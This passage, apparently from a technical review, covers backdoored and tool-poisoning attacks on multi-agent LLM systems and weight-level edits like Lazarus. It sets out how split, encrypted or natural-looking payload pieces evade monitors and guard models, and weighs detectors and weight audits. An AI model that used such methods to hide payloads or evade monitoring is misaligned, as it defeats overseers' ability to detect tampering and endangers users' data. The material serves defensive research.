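In the attacks described so far, a single agent eventually does something harmful, such as sending credentials to a stranger, and a monitor that examines the right call can catch it. But developers increasingly divide work among several agents, and an attacker can divide a payload among them too, so that no agent holds all of it.

### Pieces in different agents' tool results

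In *Collaborative Shadows*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) demonstrated such an attack on a system with one manager agent and several specialists. The manager divides the user's request into parts, assigns them to the specialists and combines their answers. Each specialist has its own tools, and all of them share a few general ones. The attacker has tampered with some of these tools.

1. A specialist calls a tampered tool. The tool returns a correct result with an encrypted piece of the payload attached.
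2. The piece enters that agent's memory along with the result. The agent can't read it and carries on with its task.
3. Other specialists pick up other pieces in the same way.
4. After the manager has delivered the final answer, a program outside the agents collects the pieces, joins them and runs the result.

The models themselves are clean, so scanning their weights would find nothing. The trigger is a request that leads the agents to call the right combination of tools. Zhu and colleagues wrote requests to do this, and ordinary requests almost never set off the attack.

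With the special requests, the attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of attempts on two sets of 100 tasks, across five models. The agents completed about as many tasks as before. On a harder set of tasks, the attack succeeded in 51% to 77% of attempts, because the agents often failed before calling the right tools. The team did not test any defences.

This attacker needs access to the tools, the request and a program that runs afterwards. Someone who can already run a program alongside the agents may be able to do damage without them. But the agents do help the attacker, because they pass private data to the tampered tools as part of their normal work.

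Two related attacks split the payload inside a single agent. In *DemonAgent*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) spread the pieces over the agent's tools. GPT-4o audited the agent's memory after each run and flagged none of the attacks, but it caught the payload every time the researchers left it whole and readable.

*SkillTrojan* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) hides the pieces of the attack in skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that give an agent new abilities. The researchers ran two guard models on a sample of about 500 skills. The table shows the share each guard flagged as unsafe.

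| Skills | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Payload readable and in one piece | 96.6% | 97.2% |
| Payload encrypted and split | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| No payload | 0% | 0.4% |

This comparison changes both the encryption and the splitting, so it can't show which one let the attack evade the guards. In the DemonAgent tests, encryption alone reduced the audit's detection rate to zero. Splitting the payload mainly made ordinary requests less likely to set off the attack by accident.

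An attacker can also split the trigger across messages between agents. In *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger* (2026), a poisoned agent misbehaves only after the messages it receives from other agents together contain enough of a planted cue.

### How much one piece can reveal

A detector that sees one piece at a time can only use the differences between attack pieces and harmless messages. Hu and Wang express this as a mathematical limit. Let P(x) be the probability that a harmless message looks like x to the detector, and Q(x) the probability that an attack piece does. The total variation distance between the two is

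TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₓ |Q(x) − P(x)|.

It is 0 if attack pieces and harmless messages look exactly alike, and 1 if they never look alike. For every detector that sees only x,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q),

where both rates are per message.

The proof is short. Suppose the detector flags x with probability φ(x). Its detection rate is Σ φ(x)Q(x) and its false-alarm rate is Σ φ(x)P(x), so the difference is

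Σ φ(x)(Q(x) − P(x)).

This sum is largest if the detector always flags messages for which Q(x) is greater than P(x) and never flags the others. The sum then equals the total amount by which Q exceeds P. Since P and Q each add up to 1, Q falls short of P elsewhere by the same amount. The excess is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences, which is the total variation distance.

Suppose an odd word appears in 1% of harmless messages and 3% of attack pieces, and the two are otherwise identical. The distance between them is 0.02. A detector that flags the word catches 3% of the attack pieces with a false-alarm rate of 1%. No other detector with that false-alarm rate can catch more, however large its model is.

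Checking every piece separately helps only a little. If an attack has four pieces and a single flag raises the alarm, this detector catches at most 4 × 3% = 12% of attacks. Its false-alarm rate on harmless sets of four messages can rise to 4%.

The limit holds even for a detector with unlimited computing power, whereas the cryptographic theorem about undetectable backdoors in classifiers covers only computationally limited detectors. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) calls the limit a standard result in statistical testing and notes that it covers everything a monitor receives, so it also applies to a monitor that reads the full log. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) applies the same inequality to agents that exchange hidden messages and concludes that they can always evade an outside test by communicating slowly enough.

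### Two random bits and one secret

The distance can be 0 for each piece but 1 for the pieces together. Suppose an attacker wants to hide one secret bit. The attacker flips a fair coin to choose the first agent's bit. The second agent gets the same bit if the secret is 0 and the opposite bit if the secret is 1.

| Secret | First agent's bit | Second agent's bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
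| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the secret is 0 or 1, each agent's bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so one bit alone reveals nothing about the secret. Anyone with both bits can work out the secret, because matching bits mean 0 and different bits mean 1. An attacker can split a message of any length by repeating this for each bit.

All the information is in how the pieces relate to one another. If the pieces were independent in both attacks and harmless runs, their distances could at most add up. Four pieces with a distance of 0.02 each would have a combined distance of at most 0.08, so even a detector that read all four could do only slightly better than chance.

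The example hides the content of the secret but not its existence, because a customer database doesn't normally return strings of random characters. To evade a detector, a piece also has to look like the surrounding text, and the pieces in the original Collaborative Shadows attack do not.

### Removing the local evidence

To test the limit, Hu and Wang built a three-piece version of Collaborative Shadows. They kept the payload the same and made the pieces look increasingly like ordinary text.

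One monitor traced data from untrusted sources to sensitive actions. It detected every attack when the path was visible and did no better than chance when it wasn't. Another monitor scored the text of individual messages. Its AUROC was 0.86 to 1.00 when the pieces of the attack looked odd and 0.60 to 0.71 when they read mostly like normal writing.

The same pattern held for a trained detector from AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection against agents with tools. Splitting an attack into pieces was not enough to defeat the detector, which still had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84 on single steps. When the pieces also looked harmless, its AUROC fell to about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

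Running the same detector on the harmless-looking pieces joined into one text didn't help either. The AUROC stayed at about 0.50. A check for whether the pieces could be grouped and ordered into a single object scored 1.000.

Hu and Wang then tested whether monitors could block 50 attacks on agents running on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. They set each threshold to flag about 5% of harmless runs.

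| What the monitor used | Attacks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Single messages | 0 |
| All the pieces, undecoded | 0 |
| All the pieces and a set of common decoding methods | 0 |
| All the pieces and a language model's guesses at the hidden content | 6 |
| The full record, read by a trained prompt-injection detector | 10 |
| All the pieces and the correct decoding method | 50 |

The last row is an upper bound on what a defender could achieve, because the experimenters told the monitor how to decode the pieces. A real defender wouldn't know the decoding method, and the attacker could change it at any time.

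The harmless runs in this test also contained no program code, so a monitor that looked for code could easily tell them from the attacks. The harmless runs scored at most 0.120 on its scale, while the attacks scored 1.240. When Hu and Wang tested harmless coding work, its average score was 0.897. A threshold just above 0.120 would have blocked much of that work, although a higher one still separated it from the attacks.

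The zero for undecoded pieces also doesn't show that the full set of pieces contained no evidence, because that monitor searched for code too and the undecoded pieces contained almost none. Two other results suggest that the full set did contain evidence.

- Before the language model guessed at the hidden content, it said whether it suspected an attack. It suspected one in 76% of the attacked runs and 34% of the harmless ones. Since the gap between the two rates can't exceed the total variation distance, a gap of 42 percentage points suggests that the distance for the full set of pieces is at least about 0.4, and it may be much larger. The false-alarm rate was far too high for practical use, but the monitor had something to work with.
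- In a test with two, three or five pieces, the single-message monitor had an AUROC of 0.000. This means that every attack scored lower than every harmless run, so reversing the scores would have separated them perfectly. With ten pieces, the monitor caught 90% of the attacks without any reversal.

The evidence that joining the pieces restores the signal has a similar problem, because the signal in that test was already detectable in single messages. A monitor trained only on harmless runs reached an AUROC of 0.874 by looking for code in the combined text. But the pieces were readable slices of a program, and a simple check for code in single messages scored 1.000.

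None of this affects the proof, which shows what must happen if the pieces look like harmless messages. The experiments are less conclusive about how often an attacker can make the pieces look that way.

*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found that monitors often fail to use evidence they have. In its tests, the total variation distance was known exactly, and the task was to decide whether an assistant's reply contained another customer's data. At a distance of 1, a 20-line program was right every time, while nine language models were right 60.9% of the time on average. In a follow-up test, telling the models what to check raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

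### Stopping the run before the pieces are joined

The original attack's encrypted pieces are easy to notice. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues measured how soon a detector could spot them and stop a run.

They rebuilt Collaborative Shadows with three specialist agents and used five open models with between 3 and 35 billion parameters. The agents searched a company database in half of the tasks and called online services for weather, news and geography in the other half. The attack needed all four pieces of its payload. The 2,082 runs averaged 14 steps.

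| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
| No piece appeared | 1,101 |
| Pieces appeared, but the payload did not run | 553 |
| The payload ran | 428 |

The attack succeeded in 44% of the runs in which pieces appeared, ranging from 15% to 72% depending on the model. This is well below the 95% in the original tests. One likely reason is that the agents often didn't call all the tools that held a piece.

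The main detector combined many small decision trees and used simple statistics of the tool results, such as how random the text looked. It rescored the run after every step. The team set the detector's threshold to flag about 1% of the runs that contained no pieces of the attack.

The detector flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of twelve steps left in the run. Fewer than 1% of these alarms came before the first piece appeared, so the detector was responding to the pieces rather than to something unusual about the task.

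Twelve steps give the defender enough time to act because a program joins the pieces only after the run ends. The harness can stop the agents and keep their memory away from that program. If an attack joined its own pieces during the run, the defender would have less time, or none.

The false-alarm rate was 1.1% on runs without pieces of the attack but 27.6% on all safe runs. The second rate is higher because the study also counts the 553 runs in which the attack failed as safe. The two rates imply that the detector flagged about four in five of those failed attacks. Someone had tampered with the tools in those runs, so an operator would want to know about them. The 1.1% rate is therefore the better estimate of how often the detector would interrupt legitimate work. At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless runs a day would still have about 110 of them interrupted.

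The detector's timing depended on how the team trained it. The version that responded with twelve steps left was trained on partial runs. Another version, trained only on complete runs, responded later but raised fewer alarms on failed attacks.

| Detector | Successful attacks flagged | Median steps left | False alarms, runs without pieces | False alarms, all safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on partial runs | 99.5% | 12 | 1.1% | 27.6% |
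| Trained on complete runs, low threshold | 99.1% | 5 | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Trained on complete runs, high threshold | 86.0% | 3 | 0.2% | 2.5% |

### A guard model that reads whole trajectories

The team also tested AgentDoG, a guard model from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that judges whole trajectories. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports that the best version correctly judged 92.8% of the 500 runs in its developers' test set. On the split attacks, AgentDoG's accuracy was only 25.9%, while a detector that called every run safe would have scored 79.4%.

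AgentDoG flagged 93.2% of the successful attacks, but also about 91% of the safe runs. Fernandez Arias and colleagues argue that the agents behaved normally at every step, so a guard that looks for bad behaviour had nothing to find. This would explain missed attacks, but not so many false alarms.

Another possible explanation is that AgentDoG's categories of unsafe behaviour include wrong tool settings, skipped steps and wasted effort, which are mistakes small models often make with or without an attack. The study used the original AgentDoG, so its result may not apply to the newer *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), which also judges whole trajectories.

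Two general language models did no better at judging the runs. Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters caught 1.2% of the successful attacks. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters caught 56.3% but flagged an even larger share of the safe runs. Both are small models from 2024, so these results are weak evidence of how a current frontier model would do.

### One observation or the whole run?

To test whether the detector needed the earlier steps, the team compared it with one that saw only the latest tool result. They also made a second version of the data with pieces made of ordinary English words. Because the injected text makes tool results longer, they tested each detector with and without length information. The table shows the share of successful attacks that each detector flagged, at a false-alarm rate of about 1% on runs without pieces.

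| Pieces | Length information | Latest result only | Run so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted | Yes | 100% | 99.3% |
| Encrypted | No | 93.7% | 99.5% |
| Ordinary words | Yes | 77.8% | 65.2% |
| Ordinary words | No | 30.4% | 44.4% |

When the pieces were encrypted, the detector usually needed only one tool result to detect that something was there, even though nobody could have reconstructed the payload from that result.

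With ordinary words and length information, the detector that saw less caught more attacks. A detector that summarises many steps can lose the one that matters, although in theory the best possible detector can't get worse with more information, because it can ignore what it doesn't need. The problem was clearer with three outlier detectors that had learned only from clean runs and averaged over the whole trajectory, none of which reached an AUROC of 0.7.

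The earlier steps clearly helped only when the pieces were ordinary words and the detectors had no length information, and even then the benefit depended on the tools. The detector that saw the run so far did better with all five models on the database tasks, but worse with four of the five on the online services.

Detectors can often use the length of a run as a shortcut in tests of this kind. Hu and Wang trained a classifier on only the lengths of the runs in R-Judge, a widely used set of labelled agent runs, and it reached an AUROC of 0.940. On attacks with the same length as harmless runs, its AUROC fell to 0.500. A high score on such a test may therefore be weak evidence that a detector understands how the steps fit together.

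The team created the version with ordinary words by replacing the encrypted text in the saved logs, without running the agents again. The agents might have reacted differently to readable words, for example by repeating them or asking about them, which could have made the attack easier or harder to detect.

### Failure on unfamiliar tools

A detector trained on one set of tools did poorly on the other. The table shows results for the original encrypted pieces. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, where 1 is perfect and 0 means the detector caught no attacks. The language model is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on the text of the runs.

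| Test | Decision trees, F1 | Decision trees, AUROC | Language model, F1 | Language model, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sets of tools in training | 0.886 | 0.988 | 0.905 | 0.990 |
| New tasks, familiar tools | 0.891 | 0.983 | 0.849 | 0.988 |
| Trained on services, tested on database | 0.000 | 0.864 | 0.531 | 0.886 |
| Trained on database, tested on services | 0.647 | 0.896 | 0.639 | 0.951 |

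The decision trees trained on the online services caught no attacks on the database. Their AUROC was still 0.864, so they usually ranked successful attacks above safe runs, but the threshold was wrong. TMT had the same problem when its robots moved to unfamiliar tasks.

A company could probably recover some of this loss by using harmless runs with the new tools to reset the threshold, which requires no examples of attacks. It would have to do this whenever the tools changed. An AUROC of 0.864 also means that the scores of attacks and harmless runs overlap a lot, so many attacks might still get through at a low false-alarm rate.

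Removing the obvious clues made transfer harder. When the pieces were made of ordinary words, the decision trees scored 0.829 moving from the services to the database with length information, and 0.026 without it. Length was nearly the only clue that meant the same thing in both places. The fine-tuned language model scored 0.457 in this direction, better than the trees without length information, but only 0.247 from the database to the services.

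### When a longer view helps

Letting a detector see more steps adds little when a single observation already reveals the attack, as the encrypted pieces did. It helps most when the evidence is in the relationship between steps and the detector checks that relationship. In the split-secret example, seeing both bits doesn't help a monitor that examines each one separately. Similarly, the AgentDojo detector gained nothing from a longer text, while the check for whether the pieces fitted together separated the attacks perfectly.

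Xu cites a related result on coding agents that spread an attack over several proposed code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between the changes worked much better than monitors that only read more of the history. Adding it to a group of monitors cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

A longer view can also help by adding up weak hints, but this takes a lot of data. Telling a fair coin from one that lands heads 52% of the time, a total variation distance of 0.02, takes on the order of 1/0.02² = 2,500 flips. An attack with four pieces provides far fewer observations.

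A large population of agents might. Tavakkoli, Mohsenzadegan and Kyamakya (2026), in *SwarmReconGuard*, simulated up to 10,000 clients that each sent a few harmless-looking requests to a website while together mapping its contents. The clients were simple scripts, and the attack was not a backdoor, but the detection problem is similar. One of their detectors kept a running total of suspicion:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + R_t − 0.5),

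where R_t is the suspicion score of the latest batch of requests. Small positive amounts accumulate, and an ordinary batch brings the total back towards zero. With 10,000 clients, this detector caught 85.7% of the attacks and raised no false alarms.

Pooling the requests did not solve the problem of unfamiliar attacks. Another detector in the same study caught every attack of the two kinds it was trained on but only 3% of the others.

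If the full record of a run contains no usable evidence, the defender needs information from outside the run. In Xu's tests, language models that imagined a second run for comparison did no better than chance, at 50.4%. When they received a real second run and a rule for comparing the two, they were right 90.0% of the time.

To detect an attack through tampered tools, a defender could send the same database query to a trusted copy of the tool and compare the results. Any added text would show up, however ordinary it looked. This should work well for a database, which normally returns the same answer to the same query. It would work less well for a news service or a language model, because their harmless answers also vary. When Xu's monitors flagged any difference between two replies, they flagged 75.7% of the harmless cases.

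## Auditing a model's weights before deployment

Comparing a database tool with a trusted copy can reveal tampering, but this helps less with a downloaded model, because the buyer may have no trusted copy and a fine-tuned model should behave differently from the original anyway. Most buyers therefore test how the model behaves. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test with 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it.

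A backdoor is in the model's weights even when the trigger is absent, so an auditor who examines the weights may not need to know the trigger. Researchers built several such audits in 2026 but tested most of them on chat models rather than agents.

### Which training removes a backdoor

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor without anyone having to find it. They deliberately backdoored language models to behave well until a cue appeared in the prompt, such as a particular year, and then to write insecure code or a fixed hostile sentence.

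According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoor behaviour. In adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to respond well to them. This made the backdoors harder to detect, because a model can learn to recognise its real trigger more precisely and ignore similar inputs. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) adds that the backdoors persisted more strongly in larger models.

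Some later methods did better. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs the model's internal activations instead of its prompts, and trains the model to behave well anyway. The trainer has to choose which kind of bad behaviour to provoke, but doesn't have to find text that provokes it. Matsuoka reports that this improved backdoor removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. The self-distillation in *TMT* also removed backdoors, but only if the defender could reproduce the trigger.

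Another approach is to find the part of the model that carries the backdoor and switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested this on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that changed from English to French or German when the prompt contained a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations down into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but switching them off did not necessarily stop the behaviour, which other features controlled. A defender who removes the features that respond most strongly to the trigger may therefore leave the backdoor working.

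### Lazarus: seven neurons and one command

Lazarus, an attack that Zeng and colleagues developed at Microsoft, alters only a handful of rarely active neurons. The AI coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea in February 2026.

The main test used Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that NVIDIA built for command-line work. The team changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer. The edited model then produced a planted command in at least 98.8% of triggered test runs and in none of the harmless ones.

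Those figures come from recorded runs, in which the researchers fixed the preceding text and checked which tokens the model would choose next. They also let the model write freely for up to two turns. The command then appeared in 98.9% of runs with the trigger in the user's request and 98.7% of those with the trigger in a tool result or the agent's own text. In the second case, it also appeared in about 3 of 2,169 harmless runs (0.14%).

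Both tests counted the command wherever it appeared in the model's output. A harness executes a command only if the model writes it in the exact format required, so these rates are probably higher than the share of runs in which a real agent would have acted. For Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, the team also measured how often the edited model predicted a complete and correctly formatted action. It did so 26% and 75% of the time for the two harnesses that supplied the original training runs, and 40% for a third harness not used in training. For the harness with the 26% rate, 88 of the 96 failed predictions contained the right command with a mistake in the surrounding punctuation.

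Ordinary benchmark results showed little sign of the edits. The original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two edited versions completed 37 each. Each model attempted each task only once, so a difference of four could easily be due to chance. On two sets of competition maths problems, the edited versions scored within about four percentage points of the original.

### Why one command is enough

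A five-step payload can fail at any step, but Lazarus needs the model to write only one short command. If the agent can run programs and reach the internet, that command can fetch a larger program and start it. The larger program then runs with whatever access the agent has, so it could read files, copy passwords or change source code without further help from the model.

The attacker therefore doesn't need to store a complicated plan in the weights. Zeng and colleagues point out that the potential damage depends on the agent's permissions, not on the size of the edit. The same edit would do far less damage in an agent that could only search a product catalogue.

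This also gives a trajectory-level detector little evidence. The agent's record contains one suspicious command, and everything after it may happen in a separate program that the harness doesn't log. A monitor would have to judge the command before the harness runs it. An auditor working before deployment has more time and can examine the model without giving it access to anything valuable.

### What the detector examines

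The Lazarus detector looks for unusual neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer. It needs the suspect checkpoint but no clean version for comparison.

Each neuron in this layer has three lists of weights. Two of them, g and u, determine how strongly the neuron responds to an input h. The third, d, determines what the neuron adds to the model's output. If ‖g‖ is the length of g, treated as a vector, then

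size of the neuron's contribution ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖u‖ · ‖d‖ · ‖h‖².

A neuron that forces the model to write a particular token has to make a large contribution. The product of its three lengths therefore can't be very small, and it may be unusually large for the layer. The detector uses this product and four related measures:

- how far the product ‖g‖ · ‖u‖ · ‖d‖ lies from what is normal for the layer;
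- whether the neuron ranks near the top or bottom of the layer on all three lengths;
- how large ‖d‖ is;
- how closely d points towards a single token;
- how closely g and u point in the same direction.

The detector computes the first two measures for every neuron and keeps the most extreme value of each. It computes the other three only for the neuron with the largest ‖d‖. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, combines the five numbers into a probability that someone edited the checkpoint.

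Zeng and colleagues call the defence agent-built, but only the first two measures came from an AI model's suggestions, and that model had seen the attack's code. The other three follow from the mathematics of the attack. The detector therefore had a large advantage over an auditor who doesn't know what kind of edit to expect.

The team assembled 103 unedited public checkpoints and 114 edited variants of Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They trained the classifier on 151 of the 217 checkpoints and tested it on the remaining 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 unedited.

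| Measures used | AUROC | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two suggested by AI | 0.872 | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Three from the attack's mathematics | 0.974 | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 0.982 | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The full detector caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints and flagged 3 of the 31 clean ones. With so few clean checkpoints, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%.

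The test was also easier than a real audit because the researchers divided the checkpoints at random, so the training and test sets contained near-copies of the same edited models. Each of the three base models had 38 edited versions and only one clean version. A classifier could have scored well partly by learning to recognise the base models instead of the edits. Training on two base models and testing on the third would show whether it did.

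Zeng and colleagues prove that if an attack uses one neuron per token and each neuron contributes strongly enough, every edited neuron must have a product above a certain size. This guarantee weakens as the attack uses more neurons, because each can contribute less. Zeng and colleagues have not tested the detector on other kinds of edits, which an attacker could also use.

### Asking an AI model to inspect the weights

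The team also gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 two hours with each checkpoint to decide whether anyone had tampered with it. The models could analyse the weights and run the checkpoint, but they didn't have a clean version, the attack code or any hint about the trigger.

| Auditor | Checkpoint | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
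| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra never labeled a checkpoint clean, so it could be used only to flag suspicious models. Opus 5.5 gave more definite answers, but it wrongly labeled 47 of the 114 edited checkpoints clean. Both raised far fewer false alarms than the trained detector, and neither needed training examples of Lazarus edits.

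An earlier trial with Claude Opus 5 is less informative. The auditor found all seven edited neurons, but the example in its instructions happened to name one of them. A second session, which inspected the clean version of the same model, mistook a normal feature of language models for tampering.

### What a flag means when tampering is rare

Suppose a public model hub scans 100,000 checkpoints, and someone has tampered with 100 of them. The Lazarus detector would flag about 91 of the 100, but also about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about one flag in 107 would be correct.

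In general, if p is the share of checkpoints that someone has tampered with, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

pD / (pD + (1 − p)F).

The table applies this formula to all three auditors, using their measured rates.

| Tampered checkpoints | Trained detector | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 7.0% | 2.8% |
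| 1 in 100 | 8.7% | 43% | 23% |
| 1 in 10 | 51% | 89% | 76% |

Astra's advantage depends on its measured false-alarm rate of one in 103 clean checkpoints. If the true rate were 5%, which is still plausible, only about one flag in 70 would be correct at the lowest rate of tampering.

A flag from the trained detector still raises the probability of tampering from 0.1% to 0.9%, which could justify a closer look. A hub could send every flagged checkpoint to Astra and act only when both agree. If their errors were independent, this would catch 67% of the tampered checkpoints, and about 42% of the final flags would be right. The errors may not be independent, since an odd but harmless neuron could cause both to raise a false flag. The second stage would also take up to 19,500 hours of model time for the 100,000 checkpoints.

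Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false alarms, but the team's test set is too small to show by how much. If one checkpoint in 1,000 is backdoored, a detector that still caught 91% of them would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half its flags to be right. A tester would need to scan roughly 3,300 clean checkpoints without a false alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate was that low.

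### Comparing the suspect with another model

Other audits compare the suspect model's activations with those of a second model. They can look for more kinds of backdoor than the Lazarus detector can, but they need a suitable second model and prompts that reveal the difference in activations.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model that they assume is clean. It doesn't have to be the direct ancestor of the model being audited.

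1. The auditor fine-tunes the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts.
2. The auditor runs both models on a broad pool of other prompts. Let a_ℓ(x) be the suspect's activations at layer ℓ for prompt x, and b_ℓ(x) those of the fine-tuned clean model. The score of the prompt is Σ_ℓ (1 − cos(a_ℓ(x), b_ℓ(x))), which is zero if the activations point in the same direction at every layer.
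3. The auditor groups the prompts by subject, ranks the groups by score and reads the highest-scoring ones.

An auditor can train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's responses to harmless prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect model's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The two models should then differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

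The team tested this on eight backdoored chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. Prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts. A real auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so the scores of related prompts matter more. One backdoor activated when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. An auditor would get a useful clue either from prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter, which scored 6.1 standard deviations above average, or from prompts about an obsession with another fictional series, which scored 2.7.

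This works less well if the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary subject is close to it. On a model built like those in *Sleeper Agents*, the ranking scored 0.40, where 1 is perfect and random order scores 0.17. The pool of 518 groups also included a few that the researchers had deliberately placed near triggers, so an auditor who doesn't know the triggers might get weaker clues from their own pool.

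Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter backdoor to keep the model's activations close to those of the clean model. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 48%, and they conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But in the version that still worked 48% of the time, the Harry Potter group dropped from first place to 31st. Some attackers might accept a lower success rate to make the backdoor harder to find, especially if an auditor reads only the top ten groups.

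The method ranks prompts within one model, and some group always comes first, even if the model is clean. Its scores therefore don't give a false-alarm rate per checkpoint to compare with the Lazarus detector's 9.7%.

Kumar compared a fine-tuned model with the original. The fine-tuned model, which had 360 million parameters, wrote database code with a security flaw when a certain year appeared in the prompt. Kumar subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and used a sparse autoencoder to split the difference into features. The best feature flagged 25% of triggered prompts and no harmless ones.

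The choice of threshold largely determined these numbers. Each feature counted as active on its top-scoring 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts. Since 500 of the test prompts contained the trigger, no feature could flag more than 25% of them. The more important result is that all 125 of the highest-scoring prompts contained the trigger. A competing method, which analysed both models' activations together instead of subtracting one from the other, found almost no such features at most layers.

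Kumar picked the best feature from thousands using prompts labelled as triggered or harmless. A buyer doesn't have those labels, so although the experiment shows that the backdoor left a clear mark in the activations, it doesn't show that a buyer could find it. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports a similar mark in a model with only 33 million parameters, where the trigger's tokens produced unusually strong interactions between features. The tool that extracted those features was trained without any triggered examples.

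Both kinds of comparison could miss a Lazarus edit. It changes only the end of the network, so given the same text, all earlier layers produce exactly the same activations as in the original model. Kumar examined layers 14 to 26 of a 32-layer model and would have found no difference there. Haselhorst and colleagues add up the differences across layers, so a change in the last layer would have to be large enough by itself to be noticeable in the total.

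### Recovering the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues try to make the model reveal its trigger. Their scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples from their training:

1. The scanner gets the model to generate text with almost no prompt, using 510 different settings, so that some of the output repeats training examples.
2. It searches the output for fragments that keep recurring.
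3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may process the fragment separately from the rest of the prompt, its output may become unusually predictable, and its answer may change a lot.

The scanner works without information about the trigger, the payload or the original model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for checking large numbers of open models. Matsuoka reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 poisoned models and none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. Finding the trigger was harder when the payload was insecure code, which varies more than a fixed sentence. The scanner recovered a working trigger in most but not all of the six models with this payload.

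The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger could produce the harmful responses. An attacker can make the trigger harder to find by training the model to ignore inexact versions of it. Matsuoka warns that the scanner may miss triggers protected this way, as well as triggers that depend on context.

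The scanner also works only if the model has memorised training examples. Haselhorst and colleagues tried it on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Lazarus probably leaves even less evidence, because an edit to seven neurons has little room to store training text.

A recovered trigger makes the rest of the audit much easier. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) compared an 8-billion-parameter model's answers with and without a known trigger. Their detector caught 85% of the triggered answers with no false alarms. However, the test had only 40 answers, and the triggered ones all contained the same hostile sentence, so a simple text search would also have caught them.

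| Audit | What the auditor needs | Tested on | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazarus detector | The checkpoint, and examples of Lazarus edits for training | Three models edited for use as agents | 91.4% of edited checkpoints caught, 9.7% of clean ones flagged |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | The checkpoint, a clean model and a broad pool of prompts | Eight backdoored chat models | Triggered prompts scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above harmless ones |
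| Feature comparison | The model before and after fine-tuning, and labelled prompts | One small code-writing model | 25% of triggered prompts flagged, no harmless ones |
| Trigger recovery | The checkpoint | Language models outside an agent loop | 36 of 41 poisoned models flagged, none of 13 clean ones |

The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable, because some count checkpoints and others count prompts. Only the Lazarus results come from models edited to attack agents, and the detector examined those models' weights without running an agent. When Boisvert and colleagues tried Watch the Weights on working agents, it flagged nearly every harmless task, so good results on chat models may not hold for agents.

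### When compression activates the backdoor

An accurate audit can still miss a backdoor if the company runs a different version of the model than the one audited. Companies often compress a model through quantization, which rounds each weight to one of a small set of values (16 in a four-bit format) to save memory.

Many different weights round to the same value. If Q(θ) is the compressed version of a model with weights θ, two checkpoints can have

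θ ≠ θ′ but Q(θ) = Q(θ′).

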